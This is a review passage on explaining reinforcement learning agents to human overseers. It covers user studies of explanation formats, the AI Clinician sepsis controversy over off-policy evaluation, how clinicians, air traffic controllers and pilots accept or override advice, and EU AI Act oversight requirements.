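Take the robot just to the left of a patch of debris, whose action values were 87 for moving up and 41.5 for driving right. Decomposed, they look like this:

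| Move | Reaching the goal | Cost of moves | Craters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 100 | −13 | 0 | 87 |
| Right | 75 | −8.5 | −25 | 41.5 |

Software usually draws these numbers as bars. The numbers show that the robot goes up because of the craters, although going right would take fewer moves. Since the robot loses 100 points if it ends in a crater, the −25 is also a prediction that driving right ends in one a quarter of the time. This decision explanation therefore contains some information about competence, provided the network's estimates are right.

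A decision tree can show the policy itself, with an action at the end of each branch. The robot's display might highlight the path "Debris to the right? Yes. Crater above? No. Move up." The tree also covers other situations, so an operator can use it to work out what the robot would do in them.

A statement of intent is a short phrase about what the agent is trying to do next. For example, the agent in the cooking game described below displayed "I want to put onion in pot".

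All four can describe a bad decision as clearly as a good one.

### Building a house with a robot

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested decision trees and short phrases as explanations of a robot's behavior in the building game Minecraft. In their first study, 48 people watched a person and a robot work together, with a decision tree, a phrase about the robot's current policy, or no explanation. The game stopped every two minutes so that they could answer questions. Explanations made no difference to how well people knew what was happening at that moment, probably because they could already see both players' screens. Phrases and trees both helped people understand how the robot made its decisions, but only trees significantly improved their predictions of what it would do.

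In the second study, 30 people built a house from 89 objects with the robot, which could gather and craft materials but not build. All had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Paleja and colleagues divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices by how fast they had built the same house alone. Novices finished significantly faster with the phrases than with no explanation or with the tree. Experts were slower with explanations than without, and slower still when the display also showed the robot's estimate of what they were doing.

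Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already anticipate a cooperative robot, so reading about its policy took them more time than it saved. This is plausible, but they divided participants into experts and novices after looking at the building times, and both groups are small. I expect the general point, that explanations take attention away from the task, to hold up better than the exact pattern.

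The ratings are more troubling because participants rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations, even though both had the same policy. Participants believed they were working with three different robots, but all three shared that policy. Those who saw the simpler display also trusted the robot more, although it was no more competent and the experts' teams had become slower. Nobody measured whether trust matched competence, so the higher trust may still have been closer to the level warranted by the robot's competence. The researchers also designed the policy by hand, so it had none of the hidden weaknesses that a learned policy might have.

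### The form people preferred and the form that helped

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) separated the form of an explanation from its content by describing the same policy in four formats. They showed 231 people a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. Its policy came from a collection of 200 that people had specified in earlier work. Each participant received the policy as a tree, plain text, simplified and indented text, or a program made of if-else statements.

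Participants watched four short clips and predicted the car's next few actions, first without the explanation and then with it. They also stated their confidence, which the researchers converted to a number $c$ between 0.2 and 1. With $\delta = 1$ for a right prediction and $-1$ for a wrong one, the score was

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{after}}\,\delta_i^{\text{after}} - \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{before}}\,\delta_i^{\text{before}}.$$

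Someone who first answers a question wrongly with a confidence of 0.6 and then correctly with a confidence of 0.8 gains 1.4 points. The total score ranges from −8 to 8, and it falls when an explanation makes people surer of wrong answers.

People with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than people with the plain text, after adjusting for how well they had done beforehand. They also scored 2.5 points higher than people with the simplified text. Yet participants rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the program. Participants with experience in computer science rated trees and programs more favourably relative to text, although only 46 reported any such experience.

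Tambwekar and Gombolay also varied participants' first impression of the agent. Before making predictions, half the participants saw a one-minute video in which the car reached a finish line, and the other half saw one in which it crashed. The same policy produced both videos. People who had seen the crash had a less favorable view of using the agent, but they predicted its actions just as well. The format of the explanation had no significant effect on trust. The first video may have affected trust, but the data did not meet the assumptions of the test, so Tambwekar and Gombolay draw no conclusion.

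One drive is very weak evidence of how often a car crashes, and none of the four explanations provided better evidence. Even a participant who understood the tree perfectly could judge the crash rate only from the video.

### Recognising what an agent is trying to achieve

An operator also needs to know whether the agent is pursuing the intended goal. Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding one for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, a third for surviving, and the fourth for losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people a moment from the game with an explanation and asked which of the four goals the agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants also rated each type of explanation from 1 to 5.

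| Explanation | Goals identified correctly | How easy it was | How well they understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

With the two explanations of the next action, people did little better than guessing, or slightly worse. This is not very surprising, because a move to the left is compatible with all four goals. Developers should worry that people did not notice how poorly they were doing. They found the sentence about the next action almost as easy to use as the video, although they were right far less often with it. Their "very confident" answers based on that sentence were right 20.8% of the time. With saliency maps, they were confident or very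 confident in 188 of 400 answers, and about 24% of those were right.

The agent that tried to die is the most relevant to safety. With a saliency map, people most often thought it was eating dots. They did much better with the reward forecast, at 50.5% correct, because this was the only agent that expected negative rewards. The forecast was close to useless for the other three goals, so its average of 34.9% is misleadingly high.

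Saliency maps have also had disappointing results outside reinforcement learning. *CX-ToM* (2021) reports an image-recognition experiment with 120 people in which adding the maps built no more trust than revealing the answers alone. The paper suggests this is because a map shows which region of the picture mattered but not the reasoning.

How useful an explanation seems may depend on what people want to do with it. Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan (2026), in *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions! An Evaluation Of AI Agent Transparency*, compared descriptive, generative and causal explanations of agents trained by reinforcement learning. How useful people found these explanations differed between predicting an agent's behaviour and understanding it. A format that does well on one task therefore needs separate tests for the other and for judging the agent's competence.

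### Cooking with a trained partner

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) used a learned policy in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, whereas the robots in Minecraft followed hand-written rules. One part of the agent picks a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and another carries it out. The chosen subtask can therefore serve as a statement of the agent's intent, without extra software to infer its reasons.

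In pilot tests, a constant stream of these statements overwhelmed people. The final system issued them only at certain moments, such as when the person was blocking the agent's way, and waited at least six seconds between them. The analysis included 38 people, most of them experienced gamers. Of these, 14 cooked without explanations, 14 saw them as text and 10 heard them spoken.

People scored 114.2 on average with explanations and 125.0 without them (p = .136). If explanations made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 14% of such studies, so the result is not good evidence that explanations lowered scores, nor does it show that they had no effect. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of explanations from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4. A large benefit for players like these is therefore unlikely, but a substantial drop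 in scores remains quite possible.

The study was too small to be conclusive. The observed gap was about half a standard deviation, and groups of 14 and 24 give only about a 30% chance of detecting a true effect of that size. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 60 people in each group. Fernandes and Sardinha acknowledge that they had planned for a larger effect.

They also found that scores rose by 11.2 points per session with spoken explanations, 8.0 with text and 5.4 with none, and suggest that explanations may help people get used to an agent, even if they do not raise final scores. The differences between the groups were not significant either (p = .236), so this idea is so far no better supported than the idea that explanations do harm. Several people in the text group said they had not noticed the explanations until later sessions, which would have weakened any effect, good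 or bad.

Game scores also can't show whether people relied on the agent at the right moments. A player might score well by ignoring a weak agent or by relying on a strong one.

### When the explanation does not match the cause

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what really led the agent to act. Reward bars are faithful by construction because they come from the same numbers that the agent adds up to choose its action. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, and contrast reward bars with saliency maps, which software produces after training and which may not match the model. A decision tree is faithful if it is the policy itself, but it may instead be a simplified copy of a neural network. An operator who studies a copy will be wrong about the agent in situations where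 the copy and the network disagree.

Fernandes and Sardinha's statements of intent came directly from the agent's choice of subtask, but they still misled people at times. The agent sometimes switched subtasks halfway through, so a statement that was accurate when it appeared could soon be out of date.

Heinrich and colleagues found faithfulness problems in causal explanations, which people's ratings are unlikely to reveal. *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, measures trust partly by agreement with the statement "I am confident that the agents will act in accordance with the explanations provided." Participants' high ratings show that they believed the explanations, not that the explanations were faithful. The statement also doesn't concern competence, since an agent can act exactly as explained and still perform badly.

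Language models make the problem harder to spot because they can write a fluent reason for almost anything. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) asked three models to explain 91 failures by trained agents in two standard test games, including Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land without tipping over. A model might repeat common causes of crashes in this game from its training data without using the record of the flight in question. To test this, the researchers removed the game's name and reversed the order of the numbers describing the spacecraft. The quality of the explanations stayed about the same or improved slightly, which suggests that the models used the recorded flight.

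GPT-5 judged the quality of the explanations and was also one of the three models tested, although one of the researchers checked its verdicts and found them mostly reliable. A more basic limitation is that the models were given only a record of states, actions and rewards, with no access to the network that chose to fire the engine. They could correctly explain that the craft crashed because it was tilted, which is useful to a developer but does not necessarily explain why the policy acted as it did.

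Even a perfectly faithful explanation can mislead people about an agent's competence. For the robot that trained where debris was harmless, the reward bars for driving onto debris would show an expected loss of 0 from craters. That is the true reason for its choice, but an operator who didn't know the field might conclude that the route was safe.

### Direct comparisons with information about competence

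Huber and colleagues came closest to comparing the two kinds of explanation on a question about competence. They showed 134 people video summaries of Pac-Man agents, made of clips that were either random or picked by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without saliency maps. Participants had to say which of two agents performed better and describe each agent's strategy. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips improved their answers on both tasks. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, though they helped people identify some of the information an agent relied on.

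Septon and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with reward bars. Participants (127 for a driving game and 159 for Pac-Man) had to work out what each agent valued most, such as speed or keeping to the right-hand lane. People who saw reward bars for randomly sampled situations did better than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips without bars, both in driving (p = 0.017) and in Pac-Man (p < 0.001). For a driving agent that valued speed only slightly more than changing lanes, 44% of answers were right with the bars and 26% with the clips. Showing the bars with situations picked by HIGHLIGHTS instead of random ones raised the 44% to 55%, but across all the agents this combination was no better than bars alone.

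The two studies asked different questions, which probably explains much of their disagreement. Reward bars show an agent's priorities almost directly, and Septon and colleagues concede that this may have suited their task too well. Knowing that a car's priority is speed doesn't tell people how often it crashes. Clips show the agent succeeding or failing, which is what people need to see when they have to pick the better agent. Saliency maps and reward bars are also very different kinds of explanation, so the two studies together don't show that decision explanations in general are worse for judging competence.

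Both studies used clips to inform people about competence, rather than a forecast of success. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested something like a forecast, but with a virtual assistant rather than a reinforcement learning agent. The assistant advised 286 people as they answered multiple-choice questions. Some saw the probability that each answer was right, and others saw explanations such as a tree, similar past cases, or what would have to change for another answer to be right. People rated the probabilities as less explanatory than several of the alternatives, which is unsurprising because a probability gives no reason. The explanations did not change how far people complied with the advice. The researchers wrote them by hand, so the study tested how people respond to well-made explanations, not whether software can produce them.

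None of these studies showed one group a forecast of a learned agent's success and another group explanations of the same agent's decisions, then recorded when each group took control. The StarCraft II study by Druce, Niehaus and colleagues recorded when people used the agent, but its participants saw a confidence plot and explanations of individual actions together. A researcher could run this comparison on the cratered field by showing some operators a confidence report and others the reason for each move, using both robots that drive well and robots that drive badly.

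## Acceptance in hospitals, control rooms and cockpits

Most participants in these experiments played games or judged cases that affected nobody, and a mistake cost them a few cents. Doctors, air traffic controllers and pilots have long-standing habits, answer for the results of their decisions, and can often refuse a machine's advice. Few of them work with reinforcement learning agents yet, so studies of these professionals rely mainly on simulations and old patient records, but they do test the people who would have to use the systems.

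### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Besides treating the infection, intensive-care doctors have to keep up the patient's blood pressure. They can do this with intravenous fluids or with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Serious errors in either dose can be fatal, and doctors disagree about the right balance.

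Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), trained an agent to balance fluids and vasopressors using the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions. They divided each patient's record into four-hour steps with 48 variables, such as heart rate and laboratory results, and used an algorithm to group similar steps into 750 states. In each state, the agent could choose among 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of fluids with one of five levels of vasopressors. The agent received a reward of 100 if the patient survived for 90 days and a penalty of 100 if the patient died.

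The researchers estimated from the records how likely each treatment was to move a patient from one state to another, because the agent could not experiment on patients. They then used policy iteration, which repeatedly calculates a policy's value and improves the policy, to find the treatments with the highest expected reward.

The agent was tested on 79,073 admissions to other hospitals. On a scale from −100 to 100, its policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. The agent would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the agent's recommendations.

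This last result is weaker evidence than it seems. Doctors may depart from a typical dose because a patient is deteriorating. Patients whose doses differed most from the recommendations could therefore have died more often even if the recommendations were no better than the doctors' choices.

### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

Records contain the outcomes of the treatments patients received, not of those the agent would have chosen. To estimate the value of the agent's policy, Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the agent's choices:

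$$\hat{V} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{agent}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

Here $G_i$ is the total reward for patient $i$. The weight $w_i$ compares how likely the agent and the doctors were to choose the treatments that this patient received. If the agent would never have chosen one of those treatments, the weight is 0 and the patient does not count.

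Suppose that 60 of 100 patients are mildly ill and receive neither drug, and 57 of them survive. The other 40 are severely ill and receive drugs, and 24 survive. With 81 survivors and 19 deaths, the doctors' treatment has a value of 62. A policy of never giving either drug gets an estimated value of 90, because the method uses only the 60 mildly ill patients, the only ones treated that way. The policy scores much higher than the doctors' treatment even though it would withhold the drugs from severely ill patients.

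In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that in most of the 500 versions of the model built for the original study by Komorowski and colleagues, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. Jeter and colleagues argued that the bias that favours giving no drugs also favours the agent's policy. If a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors, but it hardly affects the agent's score if the agent would have chosen a different treatment.

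In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), the developers agreed that the estimate for the no-drug policy includes only the healthiest patients, but said that this doesn't apply to their agent, which gives more vasopressors than doctors do. That answers only part of the objection, because a policy can avoid being scored on the hardest cases by treating them differently from the doctors, even if it gives more drugs. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) rejects such estimates as too unreliable to use for sepsis.

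Long treatments also make it harder to evaluate the agent from patient records. The average record had about 14 steps. If doctors had chosen the agent's preferred action half the time, independently at each step, only about one patient in 16,000 would have received that action at all 14 steps. An estimate for a policy that always took the preferred action would then depend on very few patients.

Komorowski and colleagues also reported that their model produced a death rate of 22.47%, close to the 22.5% in the data. But the simulated patients received the doctors' treatments, so this is little evidence of how patients would fare under the agent's recommendations. More reassuringly, in 513 of the 750 states, or about two-thirds, the agent recommended a treatment that more than 5% of doctors had given.

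The two groups also disagreed about the four-hour steps. Within a single step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after doctors give a vasopressor. The record may then show normal pressure and a vasopressor, and the agent could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours is coarse but said shorter steps would have suffered from missing data.

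Jeter and colleagues wanted the agent to be rewarded for keeping blood pressure up as well as for survival. The developers had a good answer, citing evidence that treatments can improve such readings and still worsen long-term survival. They also rightly objected that Jeter and colleagues had tested a different model on far fewer patients and had illustrated its faults with a single patient.

Both sides agreed that the system was not ready for patients, and Komorowski and colleagues called it "nowhere near ready as a medical device". *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) notes that records show outcomes only for treatments that patients received, a basic difficulty that later research still faces. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a treatment policy can become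 more effective without becoming safer, and that its performance depends on when it intervenes. Nobody could therefore give doctors a reliable success rate for the AI Clinician, which limits what they could learn from any explanation of its competence.

### Ignoring, following and negotiating

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from newer records and showed its advice to 24 intensive-care clinicians. Each clinician worked through four real cases from the records while thinking aloud. For each case, they decided whether to start or increase fluids and vasopressors, reduce or stop them, or leave them unchanged.

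Participants received no advice for the first patient and a plain recommendation for the second. For the third, a chart also showed which measurements had most influenced how the system classified the patient. For the fourth, the display instead ranked five treatments by estimated value and showed how often doctors had chosen each one. The researchers picked cases in which the recommendation differed from what most doctors had done.

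Clinicians chose the recommended combination about 42% of the time when they had advice, whichever display they saw, and made the same choice 33% of the time without it. There were so few decisions that the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 31, even if we treat each decision as independent.

Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the chart of measurements than with the plain recommendation, and the chart also raised their confidence. But they always saw the displays in the same order, so growing familiarity with the system may explain part of the difference. Clinicians also found cases harder when they saw the ranked treatments than when they had no advice. One doctor said she spent extra effort guessing why the system had relied on a particular blood test.

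Sivaraman and colleagues found four patterns in how the clinicians reasoned:

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision without being influenced by the advice |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts of a recommendation and changed or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed a recommendation completely or rejected it |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

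The AI Clinician's estimated value applies to its complete policy, so doctors who negotiate by taking only part of its advice are following a policy that no one has evaluated. This is true even when the change seems sensible, as it often does. One doctor, for example, agreed that a patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and see whether they worked.

Negotiation also makes reliance harder to measure. Measures such as RAIR and RSR require a known right answer and a clear switch from one answer to another, but here nobody knew the right answer and many clinicians adopted half of the advice. Seniority did not explain who accepted the advice. Both clinicians in the "trust" group were senior physicians, as were five of the seven who ignored the system.

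### Did explanations change prescriptions?

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment, in which 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed exact doses. After four practice cases, each doctor treated 12 patients from a set of 24. The doctors saw medical data for every patient and, for some, also saw the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or the recommendation with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient in different conditions, so the researchers could compare their prescriptions.

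| Information added | Average change in fluids (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (mcg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes were statistically significant for both kinds of AI advice, but not for other doctors' doses. Adding an explanation made no substantial difference. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice.

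The table gives only the size of the change, so an increase of 50 ml and a decrease of 50 ml both count as 50. The figures alone therefore don't show whether doctors moved towards the recommendation. They also don't show whether prescriptions improved, because nobody knew the best dose. Prescriptions varied less between doctors when the suggested dose was lower than the usual one, but more when it was higher.

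The system had assigned the patient to a state, and the explanation listed the five measurements that best matched that state's typical patient. This explained why the system had grouped the patient with certain others, but not why a particular dose should help. The chart of measurements in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues had the same limitation. So neither result rules out a benefit from better explanations, especially ones about how well the recommended treatment has worked for similar patients.

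### Recognising dangerous advice

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would stop a harmful recommendation. The study used a mock intensive-care room with working monitors, a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors treated six patients. The computer gave safe advice in four cases and recommended an extreme dose in two. The researchers had written all the advice themselves, so the results do not measure how often the AI Clinician would be wrong.

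Doctors prescribed first, then saw the recommendation and could change their prescription. They also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes doctors who did not stop the recommendation but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. This count is generous because doctors had asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation.

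Even so, the doctors distinguished safe advice from unsafe advice much better than participants did in many of the experiments with novices. Their task was made easier because the unsafe doses were extreme and appeared in a third of the cases. If a real system gave unsafe advice once in 100 recommendations and doctors stopped the same shares as in the study, then out of every 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. After so many unnecessary interventions, they might start checking less carefully.

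Each recommendation came with four explanations: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, how the dose was expected to affect short-term mortality, which measurements mattered most, and which past patients had influenced the advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. They looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 gaze fixations compared with 704 for safe advice.

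Doctors fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe. This increase of about 25% was not statistically significant, and Nagendran and colleagues conclude that explanations did not appear to protect doctors from bad advice, but they acknowledge that the study was too small to detect a difference reliably. Doctors may also have looked at an explanation without it influencing their decision. There is stronger evidence that doctors stopped most of the dangerous doses, probably because they already knew what a reasonable dose was.

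### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Air traffic controllers have to keep aircraft a safe distance apart. When two aircraft are on course to pass too close, a controller can change the heading, speed or altitude of either one. Several solutions may be equally safe, so a controller can reject sound advice just because she would have solved the problem differently.

In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013), 16 professional air traffic controllers worked with simulated traffic. They accepted automated advice more often, agreed with it more and responded faster when it matched their own way of solving conflicts.

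The researchers produced the matching advice without an algorithm, by recording each controller's earlier solutions and replaying them as if they came from automation. This guaranteed a match, yet controllers rejected 61 of the 256 replayed solutions (23.8%), according to TU Delft, where Westin and Borst worked.

One possible reason is that people are inconsistent. If a controller turns the first of two aircraft six times out of seven and the second the rest of the time, she might reject a replay of her own decision about a quarter of the time, even with no prejudice against machines. She might also dislike advice from any source, including a colleague. Westin, Borst and Hilburn followed up with 14 controllers in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, testing the effects of inconsistency, the supposed source of the advice and how the display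 presented it.

The benefit of matching advice to a person's style is not firmly established. In *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016), nine trainee controllers again accepted matching advice more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. A study this small could easily have missed a real effect.

These studies also don't show whether controllers can recognise when automation has a better solution than theirs. A replay of a controller's own decision is a solution she has already thought of, so her acceptance of it is weak evidence of whether she would rely on a more competent agent.

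The later European project MAHALO used models that had learned to solve conflicts. Researchers recorded how 36 working controllers in two countries handled traffic and trained models on the recordings. They compared advice based on the individual controller's style, advice based on the group's average style and advice from a model optimised for good solutions. This comparison is more useful for reinforcement learning, because an optimised agent will sometimes propose solutions that no controller would choose. The researchers also varied the display, from a simple line showing the proposed course to a diagram with a written explanation.

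### Pilots and the X-62A

DARPA, the American military's advanced research agency, made pilots' trust an explicit subject of its Air Combat Evolution programme and chose dogfighting (close combat between aircraft) as the test. In 2020, an agent trained by reinforcement learning beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights. However, the agent had perfect information about its opponent's position, which a real aircraft would not have.

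In 2021, DARPA described how it planned to measure pilots' trust in an agent during flight. Researchers at the University of Iowa fitted a small jet trainer with sensors to record a pilot's physiological responses. A safety pilot in the front seat would carry out the agent's commands by hand, so that the pilot in the back seat would feel as if the agent were flying. Later, pilots would take on wider battle-management tasks while the agent handled the dogfight.

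Measurements such as heart rate and gaze avoid some weaknesses of questionnaires but are hard to interpret. A pilot's heart rate may rise because she distrusts the agent or because the aircraft is turning sharply. If she rarely looks up from her other task to check the agent, she probably trusts it, but her trust may be misplaced. To find out, researchers would also have to observe her with an agent that flies badly.

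Agents first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. In 2023, an agent flew it against a human-piloted F-16 in the first such dogfights between real aircraft. Pilots on board the X-62A could switch the agent off, and DARPA reported in April 2024 that they had not needed to during the dogfights. This is encouraging evidence about safety under the test conditions, but it doesn't measure trust, because even a pilot who deeply distrusted the agent would have no reason to intervene if nothing went wrong.

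DARPA also reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Developers need to make such changes, but a pilot who has learned an agent's weaknesses on one flight can't assume they will be the same on the next.

In May 2024, Frank Kendall, then the civilian head of the US Air Force, rode in the X-62A while an agent flew it. The Associated Press reported that he had seen enough to trust such an agent to decide whether to launch weapons. One flight is very little evidence for that trust, and manoeuvring well against another aircraft is a different ability from judging when to use lethal force.

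### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk AI systems, which include many AI-based medical devices. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their capabilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override their output, and stop them.

These duties do not yet apply. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment moved their start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists directly, such as safety components in electricity supply, and the later one to AI in products covered by existing safety legislation.

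Article 13 is closer to a competence explanation because it requires instructions that describe a system's capabilities and limitations, including its accuracy and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. A provider of the AI Clinician would therefore need better evidence than the disputed estimates from patient records.

Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could train doctors about automation bias and give them a stop button without knowing how often the doctors would use it correctly. Developers could test this by adapting the experiment by Festor and colleagues, mixing safe and unsafe recommendations and counting how many of each the doctors stop. The unsafe recommendations should include errors that are less obvious than extreme doses.

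The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to an agent in a fighter aircraft. Article 14 does not apply directly to air traffic control either, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when writing certain aviation rules.

In the 2024 edition of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes explanations for developers and investigators from explanations for people using a system in operation. EASA asks that users receive understandable and relevant information, in enough detail and at the right time. Timing matters because an air traffic controller may have only seconds to resolve a conflict, while an investigator can study the same decision for weeks. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team, but leaves reinforcement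 learning for later guidance.

The US Food and Drug Administration has indicated that treatment advice systems like the AI Clinician should count as medical devices, as Sivaraman and colleagues note. Such regulation can make a system more trustworthy, but it doesn't determine whether a doctor will follow a particular recommendation.

### Why professionals accept or refuse advice

Several clinicians in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues said their trust would depend mainly on evidence that the system improved patients' outcomes. The doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' study rated evidence from randomised trials as more important (3.33 on a five-point scale) than evidence from observational studies (3.01).

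Running a convincing trial is difficult if doctors ignore the system's advice. Suppose full compliance would reduce mortality from 20% to 16%, but advice raises agreement with the system only from 33% to 42%, as it did in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues. If the benefit is proportional to the number of decisions that change, mortality would fall by only about half a percentage point. A trial would need around 1,400 patients in each group to detect the full benefit reliably, but about 86,000 to detect the smaller one.

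Some clinicians suggested checking whether patients did better when doctors accepted the advice. This would be easier but could be misleading, because clinicians were more willing to accept unexpected advice for stable patients. Those patients are more likely to survive anyway, so the system could appear to save lives even if its advice had no effect.

Clinicians also cared whether the system fit established practice. Eight of the 24 expected it to follow treatment guidelines, which usually recommend fluids before vasopressors. Others objected to details, such as a recommendation of 75 ml of fluid over four hours, which one doctor compared to "sprinkling water on her". The system had grouped doses by how often they appeared in the records, which produced amounts that doctors considered pointless.

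One clinician suggested testing whether the system agreed with his own decisions 95% of the time. Agreement would make the system easier to accept and could save him work, but it would not show that his decisions were right. The same problem arises in air traffic control. Professionals are likely to welcome advice that always matches their habits, but an agent has to depart from those habits to improve on them.

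Professionals may also have good reasons to reject advice from a competent agent. Eleven clinicians wanted to examine the patient with tests such as ultrasound, which would provide information the AI Clinician didn't have. A useful explanation of the agent's competence could include which information the agent lacks and how much that is likely to matter.

Liability may also encourage caution. *Artificial intelligence in health care* discusses accountability and safety using the AI Clinician as its example. If a patient dies, a doctor who gave an unusual dose on a computer's advice may have more to explain than one who can point to the guideline she followed. A doctor could therefore refuse advice that she believes is slightly better for the patient. None of these experiments varied who would be held responsible, so they can't show how strong this effect is.

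Explanations seem to have influenced clinicians' opinions more than their decisions. They made the AI Clinician seem more useful in one study, but neither study found that they made clinicians follow its advice more. An explanation could still lead an individual clinician to accept or reject the advice. The ranked treatments persuaded one to give fluids instead of restarting vasopressors, while another rejected a recommendation because the listed measurements did not seem to justify it.

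People may be more willing to adopt a system that they can override. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that hospitals accepted some early warning systems for sepsis partly because doctors who distrusted the warnings could easily ignore them. They also note that such systems have generally not changed treatment decisions or patients' outcomes. A hospital may therefore accept a system and use it every day even if its doctors don't rely on it for treatment decisions.
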